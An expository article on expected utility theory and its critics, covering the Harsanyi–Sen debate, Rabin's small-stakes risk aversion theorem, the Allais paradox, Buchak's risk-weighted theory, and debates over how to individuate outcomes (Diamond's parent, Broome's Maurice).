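According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen regarded the aggregation theorem as "primarily a representation theorem", a mathematical achievement that had little to do with utilitarianism proper. They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse this critique without examining it further, while those who worked with utilitarian formulas made little effort to answer it. In 1991, the economist John Weymark brought the critique to wider attention with his chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The chapter covers both the aggregation theorem and a second result of Harsanyi's, in which an impartial observer chooses between lotteries as if she had an equal chance of being each member of society. She too ranks them by a sum of vNM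 utilities, so the same question about welfare arises.

Harsanyi's replies did not address Sen's objection. Sen wrote that, when the subject is welfare, "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only" (his term for vNM utilities). Harsanyi replied that if society is going to maximize a weighted sum of vNM utilities, refusing to call them welfare only disguises the fact that we are utilitarians. Greaves suggests that the two may have had different standards for a meaningful question. Harsanyi wrote as if a quantity needs a method of measurement, which lotteries provide, while Sen thought it acceptable to judge the size of a welfare gain by introspection. Greaves finds the first standard too strict, because even "mass" and "force" have no separate definitions by measurement, and the second too lax, because a question can seem to make sense when it doesn't.

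Greaves's own defense of Harsanyi is that the meaning of "well-being" was indeterminate before decision theory existed. She compares it to ordinary talk about the size of cubic packages, which settles which packages are bigger but not by how much. Whether a package "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide depends on whether "twice as big" refers to length, area or volume. If she is right, Harsanyi made a vague term precise in one permissible way, rather than confusing vNM utility with some other, definite quantity. He then showed that the (weighted) utilitarian claim, understood in this way, is true if his assumptions are. Physicists did something similar with "mass" after relativity, when they had to choose between two quantities that Newton's followers had not distinguished.

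On this view, part of the disagreement about the $100 disappears. One person says that the town should maximize total welfare, where welfare is the square root of money. The other says that welfare is proportional to money and that the town should give priority to the worse off. Both will choose $36 each and accept the same lotteries for Ann and Ben, so they differ only in which quantity they call welfare. But the same reasoning weakens Harsanyi's original claim. If "welfare" was indeterminate, he could not have shown that the nineteenth-century utilitarians were right, because their view is false on other permissible readings of the word.

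The defense also works only if there is no other way to fix the scale. Greaves considers three alternatives. A hedonist, who thinks that welfare consists in happiness, might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states and treat each level as one unit, but this requires there to be only finitely many levels between any two states. If happiness turns out to depend on some measurable feature of the brain, such as how fast certain neurons fire, we could use that feature's scale, but this depends on future discoveries in neuroscience. Or we might divide a life into components, such as health and education, and look for a scale on which their contributions add up. This fails if the value of one component depends on the others, as the value of a large house may depend on one's health. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" either refers to a quantity on the vNM scale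 or is indeterminate between that quantity and others.

Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse tried another answer to Sen, based on measurement theory. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not think their proposal succeeds as a normative argument. A hedonist has a more direct reason to side with Sen. If happiness has its own scale, whether it matches the scale we get from lotteries is a factual question, and a person as cautious as Nora might be four times as happy with $100 as with $25.

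## A refused coin toss and the Allais choices: utility, money and attitudes to risk

Expected utility theory does not always recommend the option with the highest expected payoff in money, though many people think it does. Nora maximizes expected utility, yet she would trade a coin toss that pays $50 on average for $25 in cash. People rank lotteries by expected money only if each extra dollar adds the same utility for them, and no axiom requires that. Utility can curve, but that does not guarantee that every reasonable attitude to risk fits some curve.

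Suppose a friend offers Omar a coin toss on which he would lose $100 or gain $110. He would gain $5 on average, but he refuses. Economists call a person risk-averse if she would rather have a lottery's average payoff for certain than the lottery itself. If she maximizes expected utility, her utility function is then concave, which means that each further dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

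A concave function can explain Omar's refusal if he is poor. Let his utility be the square root of his total wealth. If he has $500, the toss would leave him with $610 or $400, for an expected utility of 22.35, slightly less than the 22.36 he gets by refusing. If he has $1,000, the toss has an expected utility of 31.66, compared with 31.62 for refusing, so he should accept. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so someone with a smooth utility function accepts every favorable bet once the stakes are small enough. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) attributes this general result to Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt.

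Yet wealthy people also refuse such bets. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of clients of an American bank, where the clients' median wealth was above $10 million and 71% rejected a hypothetical coin toss to lose $500 or gain $550. Curvature alone can explain these refusals only if the utility function bends noticeably over a few hundred dollars at every level of wealth.

### Rabin's theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed what such a function would imply. Suppose that Omar's utility is a concave function of his wealth and that he would refuse the $100/$110 toss however much he owned. Let s be the average slope of his utility over the last $100 he owns, so that losing that $100 would lower his utility by 100 × s. Since he refuses the toss, gaining $110 must raise his utility by no more than 100 × s, so the average slope over that $110 is at most 10/11 of s.

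If Omar already had the extra $110, he would refuse the toss again. A second $110 is therefore worth no more to him than the last $100 he would then own. Because the curve never gets steeper, the average slope over that $100 is at most 10/11 of s, and the average slope over the second $110 is at most (10/11)² of s. The same reasoning applies to the third $110 and to every one after it. All possible gains together are therefore worth at most

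110s × (10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …) = 110s × 10 = 1,100s.

Losses become more serious at a similar rate. Losing $110 costs Omar at least 110s, since the slope is at least s over the extra $10 as well. With $110 less, he would still refuse the toss, even though winning would restore his present wealth. Losing another $100 must then cost at least as much as regaining the $110 is worth, so the average slope over the next $110 down is at least 1.1 times as great. After nine such steps he has lost $990, at a cost of at least

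110s × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸) ≈ 1,494s.

Losing $1,000 would lower Omar's utility by more than any gain could raise it, so he must refuse to risk $1,000 on a fair coin toss whatever the prize, even a billion dollars.

Rabin's result holds whatever Omar would do if he were a billionaire. Mu and colleagues report another version, in which a person refuses the $100/$110 toss only when his wealth is below $300,000. If he has less than $290,000, he must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

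Hardly anyone would refuse that, so something in the description of Omar must be wrong. In 2001, Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler blamed expected utility theory, but the proof also assumes that the outcomes of the toss are levels of wealth.

### Wealth or changes in wealth

Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not specify what the prizes are. They could be the amounts Omar owns after the toss, or the amounts he gains and loses. Most economists who apply the theory use final wealth, but their textbooks often mention only utility from "money", without explaining whether this is a stock or a flow.

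Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a utility function for changes in wealth that avoids Rabin's conclusion. A change of y dollars has utility y^0.9 if y is at least 1, and 0.9y + 0.1 if it is less. Someone with this function won't risk $100 on a coin toss for a gain of less than about $149, so she refuses Omar's toss at every level of wealth. But she will risk $1,680 for a gain of $3,412, and $10,000 for a gain of $24,760. Her utility function is concave, and at each level of wealth her preferences between gains and losses satisfy all the axioms. Rabin's argument therefore refutes the combination of the axioms with concavity, repeated refusal and outcomes defined as final wealth, but not the claim that people's preferences satisfy the axioms.

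The drawback of this reply is that a person's choices can depend on how someone divides the same final amounts into a starting point and a change. Suppose Omar has Cox and Sadiraj's function and can choose between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $900 or $1,110. The sure amount has a utility of 501 and the lottery has an expected utility of 503, so he takes the lottery. If we first give him $1,000 and then offer the $100/$110 toss, he refuses, although the possible final amounts are the same.

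Rubinstein asks what such a person will do if he receives the lottery's $1,000 before the toss and has a last chance to cancel the toss. Omar may pay $1 to swap a $1,000 voucher for the lottery, pocket the $1,000, and then pay another $1 to cancel the toss. He ends up with $998 when he could have had $1,000. He can avoid this if he foresees his second choice or sticks to his first, but the theorem gives no guidance here because it applies separately to his preferences at each starting point and does not connect them. Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether a person with such preferences is vulnerable to money pumps.

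The reply also led to a dispute over what "expected utility theory" means. Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, objects that utility of changes is the reference dependence of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, and that it is a major break with expected utility theory. He is right if the term means the economists' traditional model of people who care about final wealth, while Rubinstein and Cox and Sadiraj are right if it means a set of axioms for preferences over lotteries. On either meaning, anyone who defends Omar's refusals as rational still has to explain why it should matter whether he thinks of $900 as a gain of $900 or as a gain of $1,000 followed by a loss of $100.

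Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, tested whether it does matter to people. They offered 77 students in Rotterdam an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11, and 88% refused. They then offered each student two choices with the same final amounts and the same probabilities, which were close to one half and adjusted to the student's earlier answers. In one, students first received a payment and then decided whether to risk €10 of it, and 78% declined. In the other, they chose between €10 for certain and a chance of €21, with no losses, and 62% took the certain €10.

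The difference is evidence against any theory on which only final wealth matters, but it is not large, and with so few students it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Most of the students chose the safe option even when no loss was possible, so fear of losses can't fully explain caution about small stakes. Bleichrodt and colleagues expected this caution, since people tend to underweight the chance of the better of two gains.

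Caution among gains also creates a problem for Cox and Sadiraj's reply, as they themselves show. Suppose that someone prefers x dollars for certain to an even chance of x − 100 or x + 110, for every x above 100. She must then prefer $6,000 for certain to an even chance of $4,000 or any other prize, however large, even if her concave utility function is defined on changes in wealth. Their own utility function avoids this result because someone who has it accepts the lottery over x − 100 and x + 110 when x is large, as Omar did with x = 1,000. Real people may refuse it even then. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that Cox and others later offered 41 German students choices of this form, and that a majority preferred the sure amount at each of six values of x between €3,000 and €110,000. Majorities at six separate amounts are weaker evidence than one person who would refuse at all of them, but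 they suggest that redefining the outcomes may not be enough to save expected utility as a description of how people choose.

Rubinstein (2006), in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, draws a more skeptical lesson. He describes an impatient man who will always give up two apples tomorrow for one today if he has none today, and one apple tomorrow for a second one today. If the man cares only about which apples he eats on which dates, he must accept a single apple now in place of an apple a day for life starting on day 18. Rubinstein doubts that any set of assumptions is free of absurd consequences when applied far from the situations it was devised for. This is a good reason not to reject a theory because of one calculation, but it doesn't help Omar decide whether to take the toss.

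### The risks Omar already has

Omar's wealth is uncertain even if he refuses the toss, since his house, his pension and his health all carry risks. Mu and colleagues show that when this background risk is large enough, he should accept the toss under almost any theory. They assume only that he respects stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every sum of money, it gives him at least as good a chance of ending up with that sum or more.

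Let W be what Omar will own without the toss, and let the target be any amount, such as $50,000. Winning $110 lifts him to the target if W is less than $110 short of it. Losing $100 drops him below the target if W exceeds it by less than $100. If W is spread out widely, it is about equally likely to fall in adjacent narrow bands of the same width. It is then more likely to fall in the $110 below the target than in the $100 above it, so the toss improves his chance of reaching the target. If this is true of every target, taking the toss dominates refusing it.

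The necessary spread depends on the shape of the distribution. A standard deviation of $1,557 is enough for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and thick tails, and about $10,500 is enough for a normal distribution with a mean of $100,000 if Omar's wealth can't fall below zero. Mu and colleagues estimate that if someone has $100,000 in a fund that tracks the American stock market, the standard deviation of its value is about $1,000 at the end of the day and $15,000 at the end of the year. If that investor refuses an independent $100/$110 toss, he is probably violating dominance or engaging in what economists call narrow framing, which means considering the toss in isolation from his other risks.

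This result also applies to prospect theory and other rivals of expected utility, so it weakens Rabin and Thaler's case for replacing expected utility. If outcomes are levels of final wealth and Omar faces other substantial risks, no plausible attitude to risk justifies his refusal, and he should take the $5.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais found a more direct problem for the idea that curvature captures every attitude to risk. In 1953 he published two choices to which many people respond in a way that fits no utility function on the prizes, whatever its shape. Experimenters usually convert his francs into dollars. The first choice is between

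- A: $1 million for certain, and
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing, and
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. They would rather not risk a certain million, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, they give up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large.

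Suppose that someone with these preferences maximizes expected utility, and write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Since she prefers A to B,

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Since she prefers D to C,

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

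0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

This is the reverse of the earlier inequality, so no three numbers can satisfy both. This holds however sharply her utility curves between $1 million and $5 million, and whether the prizes are gains or levels of wealth.

Savage explained the conflict with a lottery of 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
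|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes. The sure-thing principle requires a person to ignore those tickets and therefore to choose either A and C or B and D.

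### How often people make the Allais choices

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky used a version of the problem with smaller hypothetical prizes and found that 59% of 75 participants made the Allais choices. In 1989 John Conlisk used the $1 million and $5 million prizes and found that 44% of 236 participants made the Allais choices, 7% made the opposite violation (B and C), and about half chose consistently with expected utility theory.

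These are among the strongest results in a large and mixed literature. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalyzed data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the highest one. It also depends on how experimenters split the probability taken from the middle prize between the best and worst outcomes. In Allais's version, B moves 10 percentage points of probability from $1 million to $5 million and 1 point from $1 million to nothing. When experimenters split the probability equally, the opposite violation tends to be more common.

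Small payoffs often make both violations rare. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller in which only 4 of 79 participants violated expected utility theory with small hypothetical payoffs, and 6 of 74 with small real ones. But in a 1991 experiment by Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, with real payoffs of up to about $26 in 2010 money, 36% of 160 participants made the Allais choices and 9% made the opposite violation. An experimenter can therefore make violations of the axiom common or rare by changing the design.

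### Is independence a requirement of rationality?

These frequencies can't settle whether the Allais choices are irrational. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't settle it either without the premise that rational preferences satisfy independence.

Savage judged such premises by how people react when they notice that they have violated them. He admitted that he had made the Allais choices himself, for prizes half as large. After drawing up his table of tickets, he changed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Allais thought that the original choices were perfectly reasonable. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed students both men's arguments, and most of those who had made the Allais choices kept them. A more recent experiment, which Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck describe in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), gave Savage more support.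 Participants first reported which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy and then chose between lotteries. Many endorsed the standard axioms and changed their choices when they saw that the two conflicted.

Several studies in Blavatskyy and colleagues' review found that fewer people make the Allais choices when the experimenter presents the options as compound lotteries, which may also count in Savage's favor. For example, the experimenter can say that there is an 89% chance of getting $1 million whatever the person chooses and an 11% chance that the choice will matter. This may help people see that 89% of the lottery is irrelevant. But it may also distract them from the certainty of A, which Allais thought they had good reason to care about. We can't tell from the experiments which presentation distorts people's judgment.

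In 1952, Paul Samuelson gave an argument for independence that does not depend on anyone's reactions. The value of one item in a meal can depend on the others, since we eat them together. But only one ticket wins, so nobody receives the prize for ticket 1 together with the prize for ticket 50. Samuelson concluded that prizes on different tickets cannot complement each other the way food and drink can.

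The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects this conclusion in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The prizes never occur together, but a person has to choose the lottery as a whole, and may care about how bad its worst outcome is or how widely its outcomes are spread. B's worst outcome is worse than A's, while C and D have the same worst outcome. Buchak holds that practical rationality requires people to take suitable means to their ends, which leaves open how much weight they should give to a small chance of doing badly.

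Her theory adds a third element to utility and probability. A risk function r turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and never gives a higher probability a lower weight. To evaluate a lottery, put its outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, and then add each improvement on it, multiplied by the weight of the probability of getting at least that much:

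u(x₁) + r(probability of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(probability of at least x₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than they do in an expectation, so the person is cautious even about lotteries over utility.

Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². The values are then

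- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02

A ranks above B and D above C, as in the Allais choices. A drop in probability from 100% to 99% subtracts almost 0.02, while a drop from 11% to 10% subtracts only about 0.002.

The formula can also explain Omar's refusals without absurd consequences, as long as he considers each toss by itself. Let every dollar have the same utility for him, and let r(0.5) = 0.45. The $100/$110 toss is worth −100 + 0.45 × 210 = −5.5, so he refuses it at every level of wealth. A toss to lose $1,000 or gain $1,300 is worth −1,000 + 0.45 × 2,300 = 35, so he accepts it.

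Buchak's theory and expected utility theory permit different patterns of preference, whereas no choice between lotteries could distinguish the two explanations of Nora's choices. Buchak also has a representation theorem, with a weaker axiom in place of the sure-thing principle, so we can't choose between the theories just because one has such a theorem.

### Choosing in stages

The philosopher Rachael Briggs argues in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015) that preferences like Buchak's can lead people to adopt a plan that is worse than another available plan in every state. The Allais lottery can illustrate the problem. Suppose Iris, whose preferences fit the formula above, will first learn whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets $1 million. If it is, she can take $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

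At that point the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 to her and the sure million only 1, so she will gamble. But a plan to gamble then amounts to B, and before she learns anything, she prefers A. If she can foresee her later choice, she will pay a small fee now, say 0.005 units of utility, to commit herself to the sure million, since 0.995 is more than 0.9901. She then gets $1 million less the fee whichever ticket wins, though she could have had the full $1 million by paying nothing and taking the sure million later.

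An expected utility maximizer has no need to pay such a fee, because learning that one of the first eleven tickets has won doesn't change how she ranks what remains. Briggs adds that people who give up the sure-thing principle lose a valuable way to simplify decisions, since they can no longer ignore the states in which their options have the same outcome.

This doesn't obviously make Iris irrational at any particular time. Both of her rankings follow from a stable attitude to risk, and she loses the fee only because she expects not to carry out the plan she now prefers. If she could resolve to take the million and keep to it, she would lose nothing. The example will be less convincing to someone who thinks rational people can bind themselves in this way than to someone who thinks each choice must be justified by the prospects that remain. Buchak replied in 2015 that her critics' arguments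 fail, but granted that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

### Estimating utility

In *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory* (2015), Richard Pettigrew holds that a person should rank options by her estimates of their utility. He uses a result of the statistician Bruno de Finetti to argue that these estimates should be expectations. His objection does not need a sequence of choices.

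Suppose that Iris gives heads a probability of 0.5, and that an option has a utility of 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if tails. With r(p) = p², she values the option at 0.25. We can treat 0.5 as her estimate of a quantity that is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and 0.25 as her estimate of the option's utility. The sum of the squared errors is then 0.8125 on heads and 0.3125 on tails. If she had used 0.375 for both estimates, the sums would have been about 0.781 and 0.281, so she would have been more accurate however the coin landed. De Finetti's result implies that some other pair of estimates will always be more accurate in this way unless her estimate of the option's utility is its expected utility.

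The calculation is correct, but a defender of Buchak can deny that valuing an option is the same as estimating its utility. Iris could say that her best estimate is 0.5, but that she ranks the option equal to a certain 0.25 because she dislikes uncertainty. Pettigrew answers that this dislike belongs in her utilities, and that expected utility theory can accommodate her choices if we include in each outcome the riskiness of the option that led to it. The dispute then becomes one about what may count as an outcome.

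### Randomizing and the rest of life

Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson raise a different difficulty in *Rational Risk-Aversion* (2024). They think that expected utility theory is too restrictive, but they defend an axiom called betweenness, which requires that someone who is indifferent between two options also be indifferent to letting chance decide between them. Buchak's formula violates it. In the last example, Iris was indifferent between a certain 0.25 and an even chance of 1 or 0. If a fair coin decides which of these she gets, she has a 50% chance of 0.25, a 25% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of 0. The formula gives this

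0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.1875,

so she would pay to avoid the coin, although she doesn't mind which option she ends up with. Bottomley and Williamson propose another theory, weighted-linear utility theory, which satisfies betweenness and still permits the Allais choices. If they are right, one can reject independence without accepting Buchak's alternative.

In *Risk Writ Large* (2017), Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg doubt whether Buchak's theory supports the Allais choices. They argue that the $1 million in Allais's problem is not a final outcome, since a person who wins it doesn't know how the rest of her life will go. Buchak's theory is meant to apply to outcomes that settle everything the person cares about. On one natural way of describing the lotteries with such outcomes, Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² no longer recommends A over B.

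For example, suppose the prizes still contribute 0, 1 and 2, but the rest of Iris's life will add between 0 and 10 units of utility, with every amount equally likely and independent of the lottery. The formula then gives about 4.33 for A and 4.41 for B, so she should choose B. It also ranks D above C, so she no longer violates the sure-thing principle. When her life might go badly or well for many other reasons, a 1% chance of winning nothing has little effect on how likely she is to fall below any given level of utility. Background risk makes Omar's toss attractive for a similar reason.

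Iris could restore the Allais choices by leaving the rest of her life out of the calculation and giving each prize a fixed utility. An expected utility maximizer can safely do this, because replacing a prize with an uncertain future of the same expected utility never changes her ranking. On Buchak's theory, the replacement can change the ranking, as it does here. Anyone who uses the theory to defend the Allais choices therefore needs a reason to count the uncertainty of the lottery but not the uncertainty of what comes after it.

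## A parent with one gift and two children: what counts as an outcome

Pettigrew's suggestion that the riskiness of a lottery can be part of its outcomes raises a more general question about how to describe outcomes. Suppose a mother has one gift that she can't divide, and a son and a daughter who would enjoy it equally. She is indifferent between giving it to her son and giving it to her daughter, but she would rather toss a fair coin than do either, because the toss gives each child a chance. The economist Peter Diamond published an example of this kind in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, and Mark Machina discussed it in 1989.

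Let S be the outcome in which the son gets the gift and D the outcome in which the daughter gets it. The toss is then the lottery 0.5S + 0.5D. Since the mother is indifferent between S and D, independence requires her to remain indifferent when we mix each equally with any third lottery, including D itself. She must therefore be indifferent between the toss and 0.5D + 0.5D, which is D for certain. But she strictly prefers the toss. No utility function on S and D can represent her preferences, because the average of two numbers is never greater than both.

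The theories that allow the Allais choices still rule out the parent's preference. Bottomley and Williamson's betweenness axiom directly forbids it. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Desirability* that Buchak's theory can't accommodate it either, since its formula never values a lottery above its best prize.

### Fairness as part of the outcome

Expected utility theory allows people to care about fairness, or about anything else in the way a result comes about, if the outcomes are described so as to include it. The calculation used S both for the son's getting the gift because his mother picked him and for his getting it because the coin landed heads. If she cares about the difference, we can treat these as different outcomes. Let S and D now mean that the son or the daughter gets the gift outright, and let S′ and D′ mean that the son or the daughter gets it after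 a fair toss. The toss is then 0.5S′ + 0.5D′, which is not a mixture of S and D, so the argument from independence no longer applies. If S and D each have a utility of 1, and S′ and D′ each have a utility of 1.2, the toss has an expected utility of 1.2, and the mother maximizes expected utility by tossing the coin.

The theorem permits this because its axioms apply to whatever set of outcomes we start with. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove (2001) observe in *The Domain and Interpretation of Utility Functions* that theorists often describe utility informally as covering everything the individual cares about, but leave the objects of utility formally undefined. Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that Savage wanted outcomes to specify everything that matters to the person. By this standard, "the son gets the gift" is an incomplete description for a mother who cares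 how he gets it.

To show that her preference is irrational, one needs a further premise, such as that only who ends up with the gift can matter. Bradley and Stefánsson use the name "ethical actualism" for a general premise of this kind, that the value of what happens never depends on what might have happened instead. They find this premise in Samuelson's defense of independence and reject it. In their example, a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it, and the patient who doesn't get it dies. They think most of us would find this less bad if a fair lottery had decided between the patients, because the one who died would at least have had a chance.

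They also argue that ethical actualism is a different requirement from independence. Independence lets us compare two options on heads without considering what they would yield on tails. Ethical actualism concerns what we may count when we evaluate the result after the coin has landed heads. A person can satisfy either without the other, so even a convincing case for ethical actualism would not establish independence.

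The figure of 1.2 was arbitrary, but Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest why the toss might be worth more than the gift. Chances may have diminishing marginal value, so that half a chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good. If a half-chance is worth 0.6 to each child, the toss provides 1.2 in total. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether we should add the chances to the outcomes or give up the axiom.

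If getting nothing has a utility of 0 for each child and for the mother, her preference for the toss also has a definite strength. She will accept up to a one-in-six chance that neither child gets the gift in order to let a coin decide, since 5/6 × 1.2 = 1. Some parents would toss a coin only if doing so put the gift at no risk. *VNM expected utility theory* suggests treating such a parent as indifferent when applying the theorem, with fairness as a tie-breaker. This preserves the independence axiom without changing the outcomes, but it ignores a real preference. If we count that preference, the parent violates the continuity axiom instead.

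### Why not toss again?

Machina raised a puzzle about preferences like the mother's. Suppose the coin lands heads, so the son should get the gift. She preferred a toss to giving it to him outright, so why shouldn't she toss again, and keep tossing?

Under the new description, she can answer that she is no longer choosing between S and a toss, because one fair toss has already taken place. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that if the parent's policy is to toss again after heads, the daughter gets the gift if either toss lands tails. The daughter's chance is then 3/4 and the son's is 1/4, so a second toss would destroy the fairness of the first. They add that the son may have a right to the gift once the coin has landed heads.

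Both answers refer to the past. If a choice may depend only on what can still happen, the mother can use these answers only by including the earlier toss in the outcomes. Her preference also gives her a reason to avoid learning how the coin landed before she decides which child has heads, because the toss would then no longer give both children a chance.

### How redescription can empty the axioms

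Redescribing outcomes has a drawback, which the philosopher John Broome illustrated with a traveller called Maurice. Filipović (2024) retells the example in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity.

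Maurice's explanation makes sense, and we can remove the circle by distinguishing two ways of staying at home. His ranking is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice. Rome needs only one entry because he sees it as a cultured alternative rather than a cowardly one.

Filipović's second example is Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers shares in Fiat to shares in Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat rather than Renault" and "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his preferences no longer form a circle either. The same method removes any circle, so transitivity then rules out no pattern of choice.

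Independence has the same problem. Suppose we label every prize with the lottery it came from, so that no two lotteries share a prize. If a ranking of the original lotteries can be represented by numbers, we can use each lottery's number as the utility of all its prizes. The lottery's expected utility is then that number. The Allais choices can be represented this way, but so can the choices of someone who always prefers lotteries with an odd number of prizes.

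Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove point out that if an orange offered with a pear is a different object from an orange offered with an apple, a choice in one situation may be no help in predicting a choice in the other. They propose keeping the orange the same and allowing the person to treat it differently in different comparisons. Their analogy is a balance with arms of unequal length, which can tip toward the lighter of two objects. Utility, like mass, is then a stable property of the orange, but a person may choose the option with less utility.

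### Which distinctions count?

Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and that difference must affect how good the outcome is. Otherwise, rationality requires indifference between them. If staying at home really would be cowardly, Maurice may distinguish two ways of doing it. If the mother's toss really is fairer, she may distinguish S′ from S. But if Herb has no good reason to care which shares he turned down, he must be indifferent between the two ways of buying Fiat, and his preferences are circular after all.

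These requirements of indifference are judgments about particular preferences. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) uses them against the view that rationality excludes only certain combinations of preferences and no preference in itself. He argues that without some limits on individual preferences, the rules about combinations constrain nothing.

Filipović objects that it is hard to say which differences make a preference rational. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly if he had just refused to visit some. If this feeling justifies a distinction, it is unclear why Herb's hatred doesn't. If the feeling doesn't justify one, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that matters to him. So we already need to know which preferences are reasonable to apply Broome's test.

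Bradley agrees with Broome that consistency needs some requirements of indifference, but denies that they must be requirements of rationality. They can come from a person's own values, such as a commitment to treating people impartially. If Herb sincerely cares only about returns, he has no basis for treating the same shares as two outcomes, so his circular preferences violate transitivity by his own standards. This reply is weaker if Herb also cares about avoiding certain comparisons. Bradley would say that Herb may then be mistaken without being irrational, but the axioms will no longer rule out his choices.

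Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, distinguishes outcomes by the properties that people desire. On such a view, S and S′ differ for the mother because she cares about fairness, whether or not she is right to. We therefore have to know which properties she desires before we can apply the theory. According to Filipović, Pettit accepted that decision theory is therefore not autonomous, and that it is not a practical guide either.

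*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* offers a similar defense. It holds that decision theory presupposes a description that includes everything relevant to the person, and that judging such descriptions is outside the theory's scope. This explains why the axioms can apply to a mother who values fairness even though they don't mention it. The defense doesn't exclude Herb, who would insist that the comparison is relevant to him.

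Filipović concludes that limits based on what people care about are too permissive, while stricter limits require a theory of what they ought to care about. He would rather stop redescribing outcomes and accept that axioms such as transitivity apply only to some kinds of decision. Maurice could then keep his original preferences without being irrational. But we would still need to know which decisions the axioms apply to, and that may be as hard to settle as which distinctions count.

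James Dreier, whose more permissive answer Filipović also discusses, considers preferences that nobody could act on. Since Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because turning down mountaineering makes staying at home cowardly. But Dreier thinks Maurice can imagine the cowardice away and ask himself which he would prefer. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences remain intransitive after redescription.

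Dreier is right that the axiom is not logically empty. Filipović replies that Herb can pass the test too, since he may well like "Fiat rather than Renault" more than Volkswagen. For any circle of actual choices, we can add imaginary preferences that make the whole ranking transitive. Transitivity therefore constrains people's preferences when we include the imaginary cases, but we can never tell from their actual choices alone that they have violated it.

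### Winning a toss that one could not lose

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires the mother to make impossible comparisons, because she must rank every lottery over the outcomes. Once S′ is an outcome, one of these lotteries gives S′ with probability 1. The son would then be certain to get the gift after a fair toss, but a toss he is certain to win isn't fair. Another lottery gives S′ with probability 0.9 and D′ with probability 0.1, which is equally impossible. *VNM expected utility theory* traces the difficulty to the theorem's assumption that the source of the probabilities doesn't matter to the person, when it does matter to the mother.

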